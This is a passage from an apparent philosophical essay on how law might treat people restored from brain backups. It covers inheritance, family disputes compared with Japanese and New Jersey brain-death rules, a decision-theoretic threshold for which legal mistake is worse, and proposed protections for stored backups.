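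The cautious rule would open the estate in August and make the restored man the first heir unless the will named somebody else. Chalmers finds it natural that BioDave should keep Dave's possessions because he is Dave. The cautious rule would instead give the restored man property because he has the dead man's needs and commitments and would otherwise wake up with nothing. For his rights to be worth much, a legislature would probably have to guarantee him a minimum share even if the will left him out. The sons would lose part of their inheritance, but at least the rule would not depend on a theory of personal identity.

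An expert or majority rule could also produce a fair result, but only with extra legislation. If the official answer was that restoration is death, somebody would still have to provide for the restored man. If the official answer was that he had survived, the law would have to protect anyone who had bought the house in good faith before he woke.

#### A family that disagrees

Suppose the cyclist's husband believes his wife has come home, while her daughter believes her mother is dead and wants a funeral. Japanese law gives families the power to refuse a diagnosis of brain death, even if the patient agreed to it on a donor card. In a May 2000 survey, 70% of respondents thought both the patient's declaration and the family's consent should be necessary. Morioka explains that many Japanese people feel a death happens to the relatives at the bedside as well as to the person dying.

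That is a good reason to let the daughter mourn, but not to give her a veto. The patient in the Japanese cases is unconscious and can't object, whereas the cyclist is conscious and can. A veto would let one relative take away the cyclist's home and marriage. New Jersey's approach is more suitable because the *NJ Decl Death Act* lets doctors rely on what relatives tell them, but only about the patient's own religious beliefs.

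Under the cautious rule, the daughter could have her funeral and a death certificate, and her father could be with the woman he regards as his wife. He would still need a simple way to continue the marriage, since the law would treat it as having ended with the crash. The rule would probably be hardest on the cyclist herself, because the state would regard her as somebody who began to exist last Tuesday, even though she would have every right that other people have.

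### Which mistake would be worse

Veatch thought it wrong to treat a corpse as a living person. According to Clinton, another philosopher, Elizabeth Linehan, replied that it is worse to treat a living person as a corpse. Her view clearly implies that hospital staff should treat a patient as alive if there is any doubt.

With a backup, it is less obvious what caution requires. The law might treat a real death as a mere interruption, or it might treat someone who could be recovered, or who already has been, as gone. Let *A* be the harm of the first mistake, *B* the harm of the second, and *p* the probability that restoration is survival. If the law has to choose one answer, it should treat restoration as survival only if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, which means:

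*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

If the first mistake is three times as bad as the second, *p* has to be above 0.75. The cautious rule would make the second mistake less harmful by giving restored people rights, because a survivor wrongly counted as dead would still have a home and a vote. If those rights removed two-thirds of that harm, the first mistake would be nine times as bad as the second, and *p* would have to be above 0.9. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the calculation shows why giving restored people rights makes it easier to justify calling the accident a death.

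*A* is probably large. If restoration is not survival, a law that treats it as survival would be wrong about everyone who died and had a backup. Safety standards might fall, killers might receive lighter sentences, and healthy people might agree to destructive scans because the law led them to expect to survive. No complaint would reveal the error, since the dead couldn't make one and the people who replaced them would be grateful to be alive. By contrast, a survivor whom the law wrongly counted as dead could campaign for a change and perhaps receive compensation.

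But a person can't campaign for anything if nobody has run their backup. If restoration is survival, and a technician wipes the file or the heirs leave it in storage forever, the second mistake is as final as the first. The cautious rule could make this more likely, because once the law has declared the cyclist dead, and before the restored woman exists, it is not clear that anyone has a right to be restored.

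A legislature that adopted the cautious rule would therefore have to protect the backup separately. It could make destroying a backup after a death a serious crime, and require whoever orders restorations to follow the dead person's instructions. These rules would protect someone who did not yet legally exist, as trust law already does for unborn grandchildren.
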